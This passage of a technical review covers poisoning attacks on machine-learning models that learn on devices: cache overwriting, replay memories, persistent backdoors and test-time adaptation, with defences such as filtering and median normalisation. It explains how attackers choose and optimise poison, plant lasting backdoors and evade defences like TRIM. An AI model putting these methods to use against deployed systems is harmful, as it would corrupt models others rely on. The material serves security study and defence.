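The paper concludes that the model is unstable below about 285 samples and that attacking it there has no practical significance. A model fitted to a handful of samples is unstable because it depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the cache. This random variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so it should be about four times smaller with 285 samples than with 16. Poison adds to the instability even though 20% of 16 is only about three samples, because three extreme samples can distort the whole fit.

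However, the table does not show a threshold at 285. Only the result for 16 samples is very different, and those for 76 to 189 are only slightly more uneven than the rest. The instability also does not protect a device with a tiny cache. With 16 samples, the clean forecaster was already five times worse than normal, and the poison multiplied that error by 31.

This result applies to a device that fits each cache fully. Many real devices with tiny caches instead take one small step per cache, as the pressure model does. A low learning rate then limits how far a few false samples can move the weights.

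Zhu and colleagues also call 285 the best cache size for the attack, based on the error caused per second of computing. They calculated this for only three sizes (285, 1,125 and 9,568), and the smallest was bound to score best because the error hardly depends on cache size, while computing time grows quickly with it. In any case, the device's designer chooses the cache size, not the attacker.

The board had room for all 9,568 records, so memory did not force the cache to be small. At four bytes per number, the records take up about 190 kB, less than a thousandth of the board's memory. The study therefore tests what happens when a device learns in portions, but not when it runs short of space.

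### When the cache keeps some of its samples

All the tests used β = L, so the device discarded every sample after one round. Zhu and colleagues had introduced partial overwriting to reduce catastrophic forgetting, but they left other settings for future work.

Partial overwriting should matter most for a short attack. Suppose an attacker gets 20 false samples into a cache of 100, then stops. A device that overwrites the whole cache at each step trains on them once, while one that overwrites only the 20 oldest samples trains on them five times. A steady attacker gains less from partial overwriting, because new false samples replace the ones that leave and the false share of the cache stays at 20%.

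A device that fits each cache fully should also recover faster, because one clean cache would overwrite most of the damage. A device that takes small steps would need several. Zhu and colleagues measured the error only during the attack, so their results do not show how long the damage lasts.

### Would a simple filter stop it?

The study tested no defence, and its attack looks easy to filter. The attacker selects the samples that the model predicts worst, then alters them to raise the error further. A device could skip any sample that its current model predicts badly.

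Collinge and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that learns from a stream, and raised its error rate between sixes and nines from 12% to 25%. The attack had no effect when the classifier skipped any sample whose given label had a predicted probability below 10%. They warn that a stricter threshold would also make the model adapt more slowly to genuine drift.

A more careful attacker could avoid the filter by making less extreme changes. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* shows this with TRIM, a defence that repeatedly fits a model to the samples with the smallest errors and drops the rest. TRIM easily removed poison designed only for maximum damage, but missed poison that stayed close to the genuine data. In one example, it discarded several genuine samples and kept all the false ones, so the model performed worse than it would have with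 no defence. This subtler poison does less damage per sample, so the errors in the power-plant study are probably larger than an attacker could cause in a filtered forecaster.

Access is another obstacle. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter all four inputs of any selected sample by exact amounts. At a real plant, the attacker would have to compromise several sensors or the link that carries their readings. They would not need to tamper with the power meter, because the attack leaves the recorded output unchanged.

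### An attacker with a separate memory

To find which past sample had the most influence, an attacker has to trace each sample's effect through every later update. Wang and Chaudhuri's attack does this with access to the whole stream, but a device that overwrites its cache no longer has the older samples needed for the calculation.

In their smart-city paper, published four months after the power-plant study, Zhu and colleagues give the attacker a separate buffer, while the device still stores only the current cache. When a new cache arrives, the attacker combines its samples with those in the buffer and finds the one with the largest gradient, meaning the one where a small change to the inputs would change the model's error most. The attacker saves that sample in the buffer along with the model's weights at the time. If the buffer is full, the new sample replaces the one with the smallest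 gradient.

This ranking differs from the earlier one only because it accounts for a sample's effect through the weights. In a linear model, changing a sample's inputs directly affects that sample's own error in proportion to the error itself, so ranking by this direct effect would select the same samples as before.

The buffer also lets the attacker improve each false sample repeatedly. In a simple online attack, the attacker makes one small change to a sample before the stream moves on. With the buffer, the attacker alters all the stored samples again with each new cache, and inserts them into the device's stream only when further changes no longer help.

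Zhu and colleagues tested caches of 2,300, 3,100 and 4,700 samples on the same power-plant data. With the largest cache, the attacker chose 95% to 96% of the samples they would have chosen with access to the whole dataset. With the smallest, the overlap was still 89% to 93%. But even 2,300 samples are almost a quarter of the data, so this result is weak evidence about a device that stores a few dozen. The published procedure also adds at most one sample per new cache, so it could not have selected the reported 478 to 1,913 samples from about four caches. The experiments must have used a different procedure.

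The next table compares errors on all 9,568 samples. The last column comes from the earlier power-plant study.

| Poisoning rate | Simple online attack | Older offline attack | Attack with buffer | Earlier one-by-one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 15% | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

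The buffer clearly helps compared with altering each sample once, but the gain over the group's earlier attack is modest and almost disappears at 5% and 20%.

The paper claims that the new attack is also faster, but its timings are unreliable. It reports that altering samples at a 20% rate takes 17.372636 seconds, which matches the total for the ten caches in the earlier study to the microsecond, although the method is different. The times for the other rates are exactly a quarter, half and three quarters of that figure. The times for the older offline attack follow the same pattern, and the time at 5% is 8.7 seconds, whereas the earlier study measured 12.4. These figures look scaled rather than measured. Even if they are correct, the new attack is slower than the simple online one at rates of 15% and 20%.

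The buffer can also become large, because its permitted size is the poisoning rate multiplied by the number of samples seen so far. An attacker with a laptop can store it more easily than one working from inside a sensor with a few kilobytes of free memory.

### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated either experiment independently. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) review attacks on power grids and cite the power-plant study as an example of moving poisoning online to reduce computing time, but they did not rerun it. They found far less research on poisoning power systems than on evasion, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure.

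Zhu and colleagues planned to extend their attack to neural networks. Other researchers have covered parts of that problem. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* includes attacks on neural networks that predict continuous quantities, but these networks learn from fixed datasets. Of the attacks described earlier, the one by Ino and colleagues uses no optimised samples, and the accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues targets an image classifier.

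*INTARG* (2026) attacks power forecasts using a fixed-size buffer of recent data, much like a small cache. It alters the inputs to the forecast rather than the training data, so it is an evasion attack, not a poisoning attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisons five kinds of stream classifier used to protect networks of connected devices, and describes the security of such automated learning systems against poisoning as sparsely studied.

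## What happens when poisoned samples are kept and reused?

A false sample in a replay memory can affect many later updates, whereas one in a cache disappears at the next overwrite. The harm depends mostly on the other samples stored with it. In the experiments below, a detector lost everything it had learned earlier when its memory was full of false labels, but when the memory was mostly clean, an attack harmed only the classes that had been poisoned.

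### How samples get into the memory

A replay memory keeps a device from forgetting what it learned, but the designer has to decide which samples to store and which to replay.

Reservoir sampling gives every sample in the stream the same chance of being in memory. When the n-th sample arrives and all M places in memory are full, the device stores it with probability M/n, overwriting a randomly chosen older sample. An attacker who supplies 1% of the stream can therefore expect to fill about 1% of the memory.

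Storing an equal number of samples per class stops common classes from displacing rare ones, but it also makes rare classes easier to poison. Suppose a memory of 200 samples has 20 places for each of ten motor conditions, and a stream of 10,000 readings includes 30 genuine examples of one rare fault. An attacker who adds 30 false readings with that label supplies only 0.3% of the stream but can expect to fill half of the fault's 20 places.

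Some devices favour the samples that the model predicts worst, because it learns little from easy ones. This can work well on clean data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) raised an image classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6% by favouring hard samples during replay. But a sample with a false label is usually hard to predict, and it stays hard as long as clean samples contradict it. This rule would tend to favour poisoned samples, although the experiment did not test that.

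### A hundred repetitions

Suppose one of 200 stored samples is false, and the device draws 20 of them at random for each of 1,000 updates. The expected number of times it trains on the false sample is

1,000 × 20/200 = 100

A sample that arrives in the stream and is not stored takes part in one update.

The figure of 100 assumes that the false sample stays in memory. With reservoir sampling and 20 new samples per update, later samples would soon overwrite a false sample that was already stored when the memory filled up, and the device would train on it only about five times. A false sample that arrives after 10,000 others has only a 2% chance of being stored, but if it is, the device would train on it about 55 times on average, because later samples rarely displace it.

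The number of repetitions can also mislead, because the device trains on each of the 199 clean samples 100 times too. The pressure model from earlier shows the effect. Its correct weight is 1.1, and the false sample (2, 1.0) alone would pull the weight to 0.5. If all the other samples are (2, 2.2) and a share s of the training samples is false, the weight settles on average at

w = 1.1 − 0.6·s

With one false sample in 200, the weight settles at 1.097. The hundred repetitions barely move it, but they keep it from recovering completely. If a quarter of the stored samples were false, the weight would settle at 0.95 and stay there for as long as the device kept replaying them.

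Clean stored samples also reduce the initial effect of the false sample. If the device trains on the false sample alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls from 1.1 to 0.86. If it trains on the false sample together with three clean ones from memory, the weight falls only to 1.04.

### Flipping every stored label

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) ran the most drastic test of a poisoned memory, using a network intrusion detector. They trained the detector on about 683,000 recorded connections, each described by 78 numbers. About 77% of the connections were normal traffic, and the rest were attacks of seven types.

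The detector learned these eight classes in four rounds, two at a time, with normal traffic appearing only in the first round. After each round, it stored a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training samples. Its final accuracy was 0.52% when it stored no samples and 99.94% when it stored 10%, almost as high as when it trained on all the classes at once.

The attacker could write to the memory but had no access to the model. After each round, they replaced every stored label with a different class, chosen at random from the others in the memory. The paper's "poison rates" of 1%, 5% and 10% are actually the memory sizes, and all the stored labels were false in every test.

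The true poisoning rate was much higher. In the last round, the detector trained on 3,545 new samples with correct labels and about 6,800 samples with false labels from a 1% memory, so about two thirds of its training data had false labels. The table gives this share for each memory size, along with accuracy under this attack and under a backdoor attack on the same memory. Accuracy without an attack was 99.95%.

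| Share of each class stored | False labels in the last round, all flipped | Accuracy, all flipped | Accuracy, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 0.53% | 99.92% |
| 5% | 91% | 0.52% | 99.82% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.52% | 97.76% |

Memory size made no difference to the flipping attack because every stored sample of the six older classes was mislabeled, whether there were 6,800 or 68,000. The detector had no other examples of those classes left.

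In Ariffin and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned detector probably got the two newest classes right and everything else wrong. Those classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test samples, or 0.52%, which is almost exactly the detector's accuracy. Ariffin and colleagues conclude instead that the detector could no longer learn even the newest classes, and that it assigned almost everything to a single class.

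The F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, supports this. A detector that classified two classes perfectly and failed on the other six would score 0.25. The poisoned detector scored 0.21 to 0.22, while the detector without a memory, which did assign nearly everything to the newest classes, scored 0.001. The flipped labels trained the poisoned detector to label older traffic as any older class except the correct one.

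The attacker in this experiment controls the whole memory, so the results don't show how many false labels it takes to do serious damage. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect on normal traffic, because a deployed detector would keep receiving it. When Ariffin and colleagues included normal traffic in every round, even the detector without a memory ended with 77% accuracy. They did not repeat the attacks in that setting, where fresh normal samples would contradict the false labels.

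### Hiding a backdoor in the memory

In the backdoor attack, the attacker gave some stored samples a particular pattern of packet timing and labelled them as normal traffic. The detector learned to associate that timing with normal traffic, so malicious traffic with the same timing could pass as normal.

Ariffin and colleagues estimated the success rate nine times, for three memory sizes after each of three rounds. Six results were between 95% and 100%. The other three were between 150% and 220%, which is impossible for a success rate. This happened because the study divided the detector's extra errors by the number of samples that had just received the trigger, and some of those errors had other causes, including triggers left over from earlier rounds.

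With the largest memory, the detector's overall error rate rose about 45-fold, from 0.05% to 2.24%. An operator who knew the usual rate should notice that. The paper describes the backdoor as almost invisible in overall accuracy, which is true for the smallest memory but not the largest.

The study used one dataset and one random seed. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the memory against tampering, looking for unusual samples in it and periodically rechecking the stored labels, but they tested no defences. Even their smallest memory would take about 2 MB at four bytes per number, so these results apply more to a gateway than to a sensor board.

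### Controlling which samples to replay

An attacker may be able to do damage without changing any samples. In Sharshar and colleagues' Amnesia attack, the attacker controls only the program that picks samples from the memory. The attacker can read each sample's label and most recently recorded loss, but cannot change the samples, the labels or the model's weights. The attack requires an insider or someone who has compromised that program.

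The attack assumes that the owner checks how many samples the device replays and how they are divided among the classes. The attacker therefore keeps the total number fixed and changes the mix of classes only within a limit. With p₀ as the normal mix, p as the attacker's mix and u as a score for each class, the attacker solves

maximise u·p, subject to distance(p, p₀) ≤ δ

The score is the average recorded loss of the class. In one version of the attack, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes. The best solution is then to replace samples from the class with the lowest score with samples from the class with the highest.

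In the main tests, the memory held 500 samples, the device replayed 50 at a time, and δ was 0.1. With ten equally common classes, a normal batch contains five samples of each. The attacker can remove all five samples of the lowest-scoring class and replay ten of the highest-scoring one, so the network gets no practice on the lowest-scoring class. Because a sample's loss is recorded only when it is replayed, the missing class may also keep its old low score and be left out of later batches.

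A second version measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the ratios between the two mixes. It multiplies each class's normal share by e^(αu) and rescales the results to sum to one, with α chosen to keep the distance within the limit. No class disappears, so the change is less conspicuous.

On a set of small photos in ten classes, this second version reduced the accuracy of a learner with plain replay from 50.4% to 29.3%, and the first version reduced it to 25.1%. The accuracy of the best of the four learners tested fell from 65.2% to 34.2% with the second version and 32.3% with the first. The attack increased training time by only 3.5% to 7%.

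The evidence that the attack would escape notice is weaker. Replacing one of 50 samples with one from another class changes the class mix by 0.02 on the first version's scale. Yet the paper reports that in that version's attack on plain replay, 95% of batches stayed within 0.005 of the normal mix. If the memory was balanced, the attacker cannot have swapped in even one sample from another class in those batches. The damage would then have to come from the choice of samples within each class, but favouring hard samples alone made the classifier better.

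Someone who controls replay can do harm, but these figures do not show whether a check on class counts, the only kind the study used, would miss it. Sharshar and colleagues suggest tamper-proof logs and a verifiable source of randomness as defences, but they tested neither.

### Backdoors that survive in the weights

A backdoor can outlast its poisoned samples if later training doesn't change the weights it depends on, but ordinary backdoors tend to fade. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known types of backdoor in the first of five tasks, each of which taught a network two new classes of photo. In one demonstration, the network initially classified a photo of a dog with the trigger as a cat. It classified the photo correctly again at the second, third or fourth task, depending on the type of backdoor.

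The team then looked for parts of the network that later tasks would not disturb. Over the next four tasks, the weights of 200 neurons important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, so a backdoor in those important for the first task was likely to survive later training.

For what they call a latent backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task. They estimate how strongly the network's loss responds to changes in each neuron, select most of the top 2%, and adjust those neurons while training on samples with the trigger. The training minimises

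loss on triggered samples + max(0, loss on clean samples − ε)

When the loss on clean samples is below ε, the second term is zero and only the backdoor term affects training. If that loss rises above ε, the second term becomes nonzero again and training restores normal accuracy.

In the main tests, 5% of the first task's photos carried a small black square in one corner. The backdoor's success rate averaged about 90% across all later tasks, and replaying old data made almost no difference. On one network, the rate was 90.6% for four methods that limit changes to the weights and 90.7% for two that use replay. On a larger network, the rates were 90.8% and 89.4%. An orange ball placed in the scene also worked as a trigger, with success rates of 82% and 86% for the two learners tested.

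Someone who can only feed false samples to a device cannot carry out this attack. The latent backdoor requires control over the training of a whole task, and the paper's other version requires tampered code for computing the loss. The attack would most plausibly reach an edge device through its starting model. A manufacturer might download pre-trained weights that already contain the backdoor, and normal training on the device might then fail to remove it.

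Guo and colleagues tested two defences. SentiNet looks for a small area of an image that determines the output on its own, and I-BAU searches for input changes that could act as triggers and retrains the network to resist them. The attack's success rate was 90% without a defence, 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. The attacker had adapted the training to evade each defence, so the results do not show how well the defences work against an attacker who has not prepared for them.

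Replay may matter more for models that learn by comparing samples, moving their internal descriptions of similar samples closer together and those of different samples further apart. In *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue that each replay of a poisoned sample would pull it closer to the attacker's chosen class. They rate this amplification as "strong", but their paper contains no experiments. They also propose, without testing, checking the memory for outliers, replaying less trusted samples less often, and deliberately forgetting some of what the model has learned. They acknowledge that a small memory may hold too few samples for reliable statistical checks.

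### Does dropping the memory help?

A device that stores no samples cannot replay poisoned ones, but it also has no clean samples to counter new poison. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection storing no samples gives. The attacker in the study could alter the photos of a single task but had no access to the model or to other tasks.

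The network learned ten classes of photo in five tasks. The attacker blurred the photos in either one or both of the third task's two classes, without changing their labels. The learner without a memory used Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps the network's outputs close to those of its previous version. The table gives accuracy on sharp test photos at the end of training, without and with the attack.

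| Learner | Classes blurred | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | One | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| No memory | Both | 62.3% → 59.1% | 50.2% → 39.9% | 63.9% → 65.4% |
| 2,000 stored samples | One | 73.9% → 73.8% | 74.8% → about 35% | 86.4% → 86.9% |
| 2,000 stored samples | Both | 73.9% → 74.7% | 74.8% → 0.0% | 86.4% → 86.9% |
| All tasks at once | One | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
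| All tasks at once | Both | 93.4% → 94.1% | 93.6% → 0.1% | 92.4% → 93.1% |

Blurring one class did more damage to the other tasks than blurring both. If all the photos of one class are blurred and those of the other are sharp, the network can tell them apart by sharpness alone. It then assigns too many sharp photos, including ones from other tasks, to the sharp class. This shortcut fails on stored sharp photos of other classes, which probably explains why the memory protected the other tasks.

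But the memory did not protect the poisoned task. When both of its classes were blurred, accuracy on that task fell to zero with a memory and to 39.9% without one. The stored photos of older classes were all sharp, so blur became a reliable sign of the new classes, and the network no longer recognised them in sharp photos. The stored samples from the poisoned task were also blurred, so replaying them would have reinforced the mistake.

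An attacker has to poison nearly the whole task for this to work. In tests on a set of 100 classes, blurring 80% of the photos in half of a task's classes did much less damage than blurring all of them, and very slight blur had almost no effect. On a device, though, a task might be a single training session, and someone could blur every image in it by smearing the lens. Blurring only some of the classes would take more control.

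A memory of 2,000 small colour photos takes up about 6 MB, which is too much for most microcontrollers. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose a rollback method for models that don't store past samples. The device saves its weights before each task, trains, and compares the network's internal responses to the task's data before and after training. If the responses have changed much more than they did on an early task known to be clean, the device restores the saved weights and skips the task.

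With the simplest threshold, this test detected 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half of them. In the second case, it also wrongly rejected about 2% of clean tasks. At those rates, if one task in a hundred were poisoned, a device would reject about four clean tasks for every poisoned one it caught. The study measured how well the test detects poison, but not how accurate a learner would be after many rollbacks.

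An attacker who has the model can design poison that specifically causes forgetting. *BrainWash* (2023) describes such an attack on learners that limit changes to their weights, and tests it on five learning methods and three datasets. The attacker has the trained model and the clean data from its latest task, but does not know the learning method or its settings.

The attacker first searches for inputs that make the model produce the outputs it gives for older classes. These inputs serve as a rough substitute for the old training data. The attacker then alters the current task's data so that training on it damages the model's performance on these reconstructed samples as much as possible. A "reckless" attacker ignores accuracy on the current task, while a "cautious" one tries to keep it high so that the owner doesn't notice the attack.

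Pawlak and colleagues found that a clean memory protected against simple blur, but it may not stop optimised poison. Sharshar and colleagues ran BrainWash against a learner with plain replay and reported a final accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 29.3% under their own attack. This is weak evidence because they give few details of the test.

### When stored samples help

Clean stored samples counteract poison if they contradict it. In the pressure model, every correct reading pulls the weight back. In the blurred-photo tests, sharp photos of other classes showed that sharpness was not a reliable clue. A backdoor is harder to correct this way because no clean sample contains the trigger, so the network can classify every clean sample correctly and still keep the hidden rule.

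Replay prolongs an attack if false samples get into the memory and make up much of what is stored for a class. An attacker with write access to the memory can put them there directly. An attacker who can only send samples does best by targeting a rare class, where a few false samples can fill much of the space, or a device that favours hard samples.

The timing of the attack matters too. Suppose a device with one sensor has processed 10,000 clean samples when an attacker takes over the sensor and sends 200 false ones. A cache of the last 200 samples would then contain only false ones. A reservoir memory of the same size would contain about four, and the attacker would have to send another 9,800 to fill half of it. But a reservoir is just as slow to adapt to real changes in the data, so the device would keep training on samples from conditions that no longer exist.

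## Can a model that adapts without labels be misled by its inputs alone?

Yes, and the misleading inputs can come from someone other than the person who gets the wrong answer. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it has to classify, usually in batches, and each input in a batch can affect the predictions for the others. In one experiment, an attacker who supplied 10 of the 200 photos in a batch could usually make the model give somebody else's unaltered photo a wrong label of the attacker's choice. If the attacker's inputs arrive in a different batch from the victim's, they can affect the victim's prediction only through what the model keeps from one batch to the next, so the attack is much harder when the model's weights change slowly.

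### How a model adapts without labels

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. For each feature, the layer subtracts a mean μ from the value z, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and a shift β:

output = γ × (z − μ)/σ + β

An ordinary network keeps using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its training data after deployment. If dirt on the lens lowers every value by 2, every output is too low. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ from each new batch. When all the values fall by 2, μ also falls by 2, and the outputs stay the same. This method carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

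A widely used method called TENT adds a training step. It has no labels to compare its predictions with, so it measures how uncertain they are, using the entropy of the predicted probabilities p:

entropy = −Σ p·ln(p)

A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. TENT takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy of the batch's predictions, and keeps the new values for the next batch. All other weights stay fixed. The step makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so it can reinforce mistakes.

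Adapting without labels can improve accuracy greatly. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) used a network that classified 93% of small photos correctly, but only 65% when they added artificial fog and 19% when they reduced the contrast. After TENT had adapted the network to 40 batches of such photos, accuracy was 85% with fog and 84% with reduced contrast.

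### Two extreme inputs in a batch of ten

Suppose a camera inspects machine parts, and one feature in its network has the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 for a batch of ten photos. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a photo with a value of 5 gets an output of (5 − 3)/1.41 = 1.41. The next layer reports damage if the output is above zero, so it flags the four parts with values of 4 or 5.

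An attacker replaces the two photos that had a value of 2 with photos that produce a value of 17. The mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to 5.66. An untouched photo with a value of 5 now gets an output of (5 − 6)/5.66 = −0.18, so the network reports no damage. All eight untouched photos are below the new mean, so the network misses all four damaged parts.

No weight has changed, so this resembles evasion more than poisoning, except that the network makes mistakes on photos the attacker did not alter. If the camera also runs TENT, the altered photos influence the gradient step, and that effect carries over to later batches.

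### An attacker who sees the whole batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of attack as the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other input in the batch. Because all the photos in a batch share the same means and standard deviations, the attacker can calculate how each pixel of their own photos affects the prediction for the victim's photo, then adjust the pixels step by step. The calculation leaves out TENT's training step, because a single step changes the weights very little.

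The tests used standard photo collections with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage. The table shows how often the attacker made the model give a chosen wrong label to a photo the attacker had not altered, when the model only recomputed its statistics.

| Attacker's photos out of 200 | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 81% |
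| 10 | 26% | 47% | 99% |
| 20 | 55% | 94% | 100% |
| 40 | 93% | 100% | not reported |

Adding TENT's training step helped only slightly. With 40 of the attacker's photos and ten classes, the success rate fell from 93% to 84%.

An indiscriminate version of the attack raised the error rate on untouched photos from 11% to 28% with ten classes, and from 48% to 79% with 1,000. The false photos can look ordinary. When Wu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to about 3% of its brightness range, 32 false photos were enough for a success rate of nearly 100% with 1,000 classes.

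### Attacking through a substitute model

Cong and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less information, who knows the adaptation method but can't see the target's weights, its outputs or anyone else's inputs. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar photos and designs inputs that make the substitute as uncertain as possible, relying on the same inputs to confuse the target.

This worked slowly against TENT. After 40 batches containing only false photos, 8,000 in all, accuracy had fallen by 13 percentage points on foggy photos and 15 on low-contrast ones. When each batch had a 20% chance of being false, the drops were 5 and 12 points.

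A method called DUA was far more sensitive. It looks well suited to a small device because it computes no gradients and adapts to one input at a time. For each input, it makes a small batch of altered copies, computes their mean and standard deviation, and blends these into the stored statistics:

new μ = (1 − m) × old μ + m × μ of the current input

The blending rate m starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005. Ten photos with random noise added cut one network's accuracy from 76% to 42%, and making them required no substitute model.

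The high initial rate helps explain this. After ten inputs, about 55% of the stored mean comes from them. Once m has fallen to 0.005, ten inputs contribute only about 5%, so an attacker who starts late needs many more inputs to have the same effect. A device could reduce the risk by adapting to its first inputs under supervision, or by starting with a lower rate, which would slow adaptation.

Clean inputs repaired most of the damage. In a test on blurred photos, DUA reached 66% accuracy when 500 clean inputs followed 500 false ones, but only 44% in the reverse order. Even at the lowest blending rate, 500 inputs replace about 92% of the stored mean.

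### More realistic conditions

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier tests gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. On a shared server, an attacker normally cannot read the current weights, see other users' inputs or deliver all the poison before anyone else arrives. The attacker in this study knows only the model's starting weights and the outputs for their own inputs, and uses those outputs to keep a copy of the model up to date.

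The poison also arrives in separate batches, between those of other users. False and genuine photos therefore no longer share a mean, so the trick in the machine-parts example doesn't work. The poison can only affect other users through whatever the model keeps from one batch to the next.

When false and genuine photos share a batch, an attacker can succeed without knowing the model's current weights, though less often. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) re-ran the Distribution Invading Attack against TENT with an attacker who could see the whole batch but knew only the starting weights. The success rate was 54%, down from 72% when the attacker knew the current weights.

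The next table compares attacks on TENT with ten classes of photo. The first row comes from Wu and colleagues, and the others come from Su and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used a different network and less severely damaged photos, so the increase in error is more informative than the final error.

| Attack | What the attacker can see | Attacker's share | Error on untouched photos |
|---|---|---|---|
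| Distribution Invading Attack, original | Current weights, whole batch | 20% | 10.5% → 27.0% |
| Same, adapted to realistic conditions | Starting weights, own photos | 50% | 19.7% → 26.0% |
| Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Starting weights, own photos | 50% | 19.7% → 33.8% |
| Su and colleagues' attack | Starting weights, own photos and their outputs | 50% | 19.7% → 73.9% |
| Same, with less poison | As above | 10% | 20.7% → 39.2% |

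The Distribution Invading Attack was much less effective under these conditions. The attack by Cong and colleagues raised the error by 14 points, about as much as in their own tests. The new attack did more damage than either. The new attack drives the copy to spread its prediction across all the wrong classes, while keeping the false photos' internal features statistically similar to those of normal photos. Without that similarity, what the model learns from the false photos transfers poorly to genuine ones. The poisoned model's error was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a model that did not adapt.

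However, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its brightness range. A person might notice changes that large, although the heavy damage already in the test photos partly hid the changes.

Methods that change more slowly were much less affected. CoTTA and ROID both average their weights over time, and no attack raised their error by more than five points with ten classes. With 1,000 classes, the largest increase was about ten points. Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than people had believed, which their results support for CoTTA and ROID but not for TENT.

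### An attack that needs a trigger

An operator without labels cannot measure accuracy, but can still notice if the model suddenly gives one answer far too often. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack designed to avoid being noticed this way. It is meant to change the prediction only for inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a wave pattern.

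The attacker knows the model's starting weights but can't see anyone else's inputs, so they practise on batches of their own photos. In each batch, some photos carry the trigger, some have pixel changes that the attacker can adjust, and the rest are clean. The attacker adjusts these changes to push the model's predictions for the triggered photos towards the chosen label while keeping its predictions for the clean photos close to normal. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the steps, so the method prioritises the first and accommodates the second only to a limited extent.

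The model gave triggered photos the attacker's chosen label in 67% to 97% of cases, depending on the photo collection, the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, it did so in less than 4% of cases. Unlike an ordinary backdoor attack, this one required no access to the original training, but the attacker's photos had to be in the same batch as the triggered photo.

On photos without the trigger, the model predicted each label about as often as before, but this does not show that the individual predictions were still correct. The attack disturbed these predictions more than an adapted version of Su and colleagues' attack did, as measured by the model's confidence and its consistency when a photo is slightly altered.

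### Medians instead of means

In the machine-parts example, two false values raised the batch's mean from 3 to 6 but its median only from 3 to 4. A single false value can move a mean any distance, whereas a median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as fewer than half the values are false. Park and colleagues use this property in MedBN, which replaces the mean in each normalisation layer with the median.

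MedBN still measures the spread by averaging the squared distances from the median, so extreme values can inflate the spread. In the example, the spread becomes 6, and the output for a photo with a value of 5 is (5 − 4)/6 = 0.17. The network still detects the damage in that photo, but it misses the damage in a photo with a value of 4, whose output is now exactly zero.

The table shows how the Distribution Invading Attack performed when the model only recomputed its statistics. The attacker controlled 20% of each batch, or 10% when there were 1,000 classes.

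| Classes | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| 1,000 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

MedBN lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 3 points and needs no retraining, though a median takes more computation than a mean. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less, but with 1,000 classes it raised the ordinary error rate from 67% to 85%.

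Medians helped much less against the trigger attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen created the false photos on a copy of the model that used means, and the photos still worked against medians. The two results are compatible because the trigger attack also alters the victim's photo, which Park and colleagues left untouched in their tests.

### Stored statistics and larger batches

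A model can also mix the batch's statistics with stored statistics from its training data, which an attacker cannot change after deployment. Wu and colleagues found that giving the stored statistics a weight of 60% did not reduce accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes. When the last few layers also used only stored statistics, an attack with 20 false photos out of 200 succeeded about half as often. More false photos could still overcome this defence.

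In the machine-parts example, a 60% weight gives a mean of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 during the attack, so the network still reports damage for values of 5. But the network adapts less to real changes. If dirt lowers every value by 2, the mixed mean is 2.2 instead of 1, and the network misses damaged parts whose values have fallen from 4 to 2.

Larger batches gave some protection against general damage. With the attacker's share held at about 20%, Park and colleagues measured these error rates on untouched photos in ten classes:

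| Photos per batch | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.9% | 34.8% |
| 32 | 40.7% | 28.6% |
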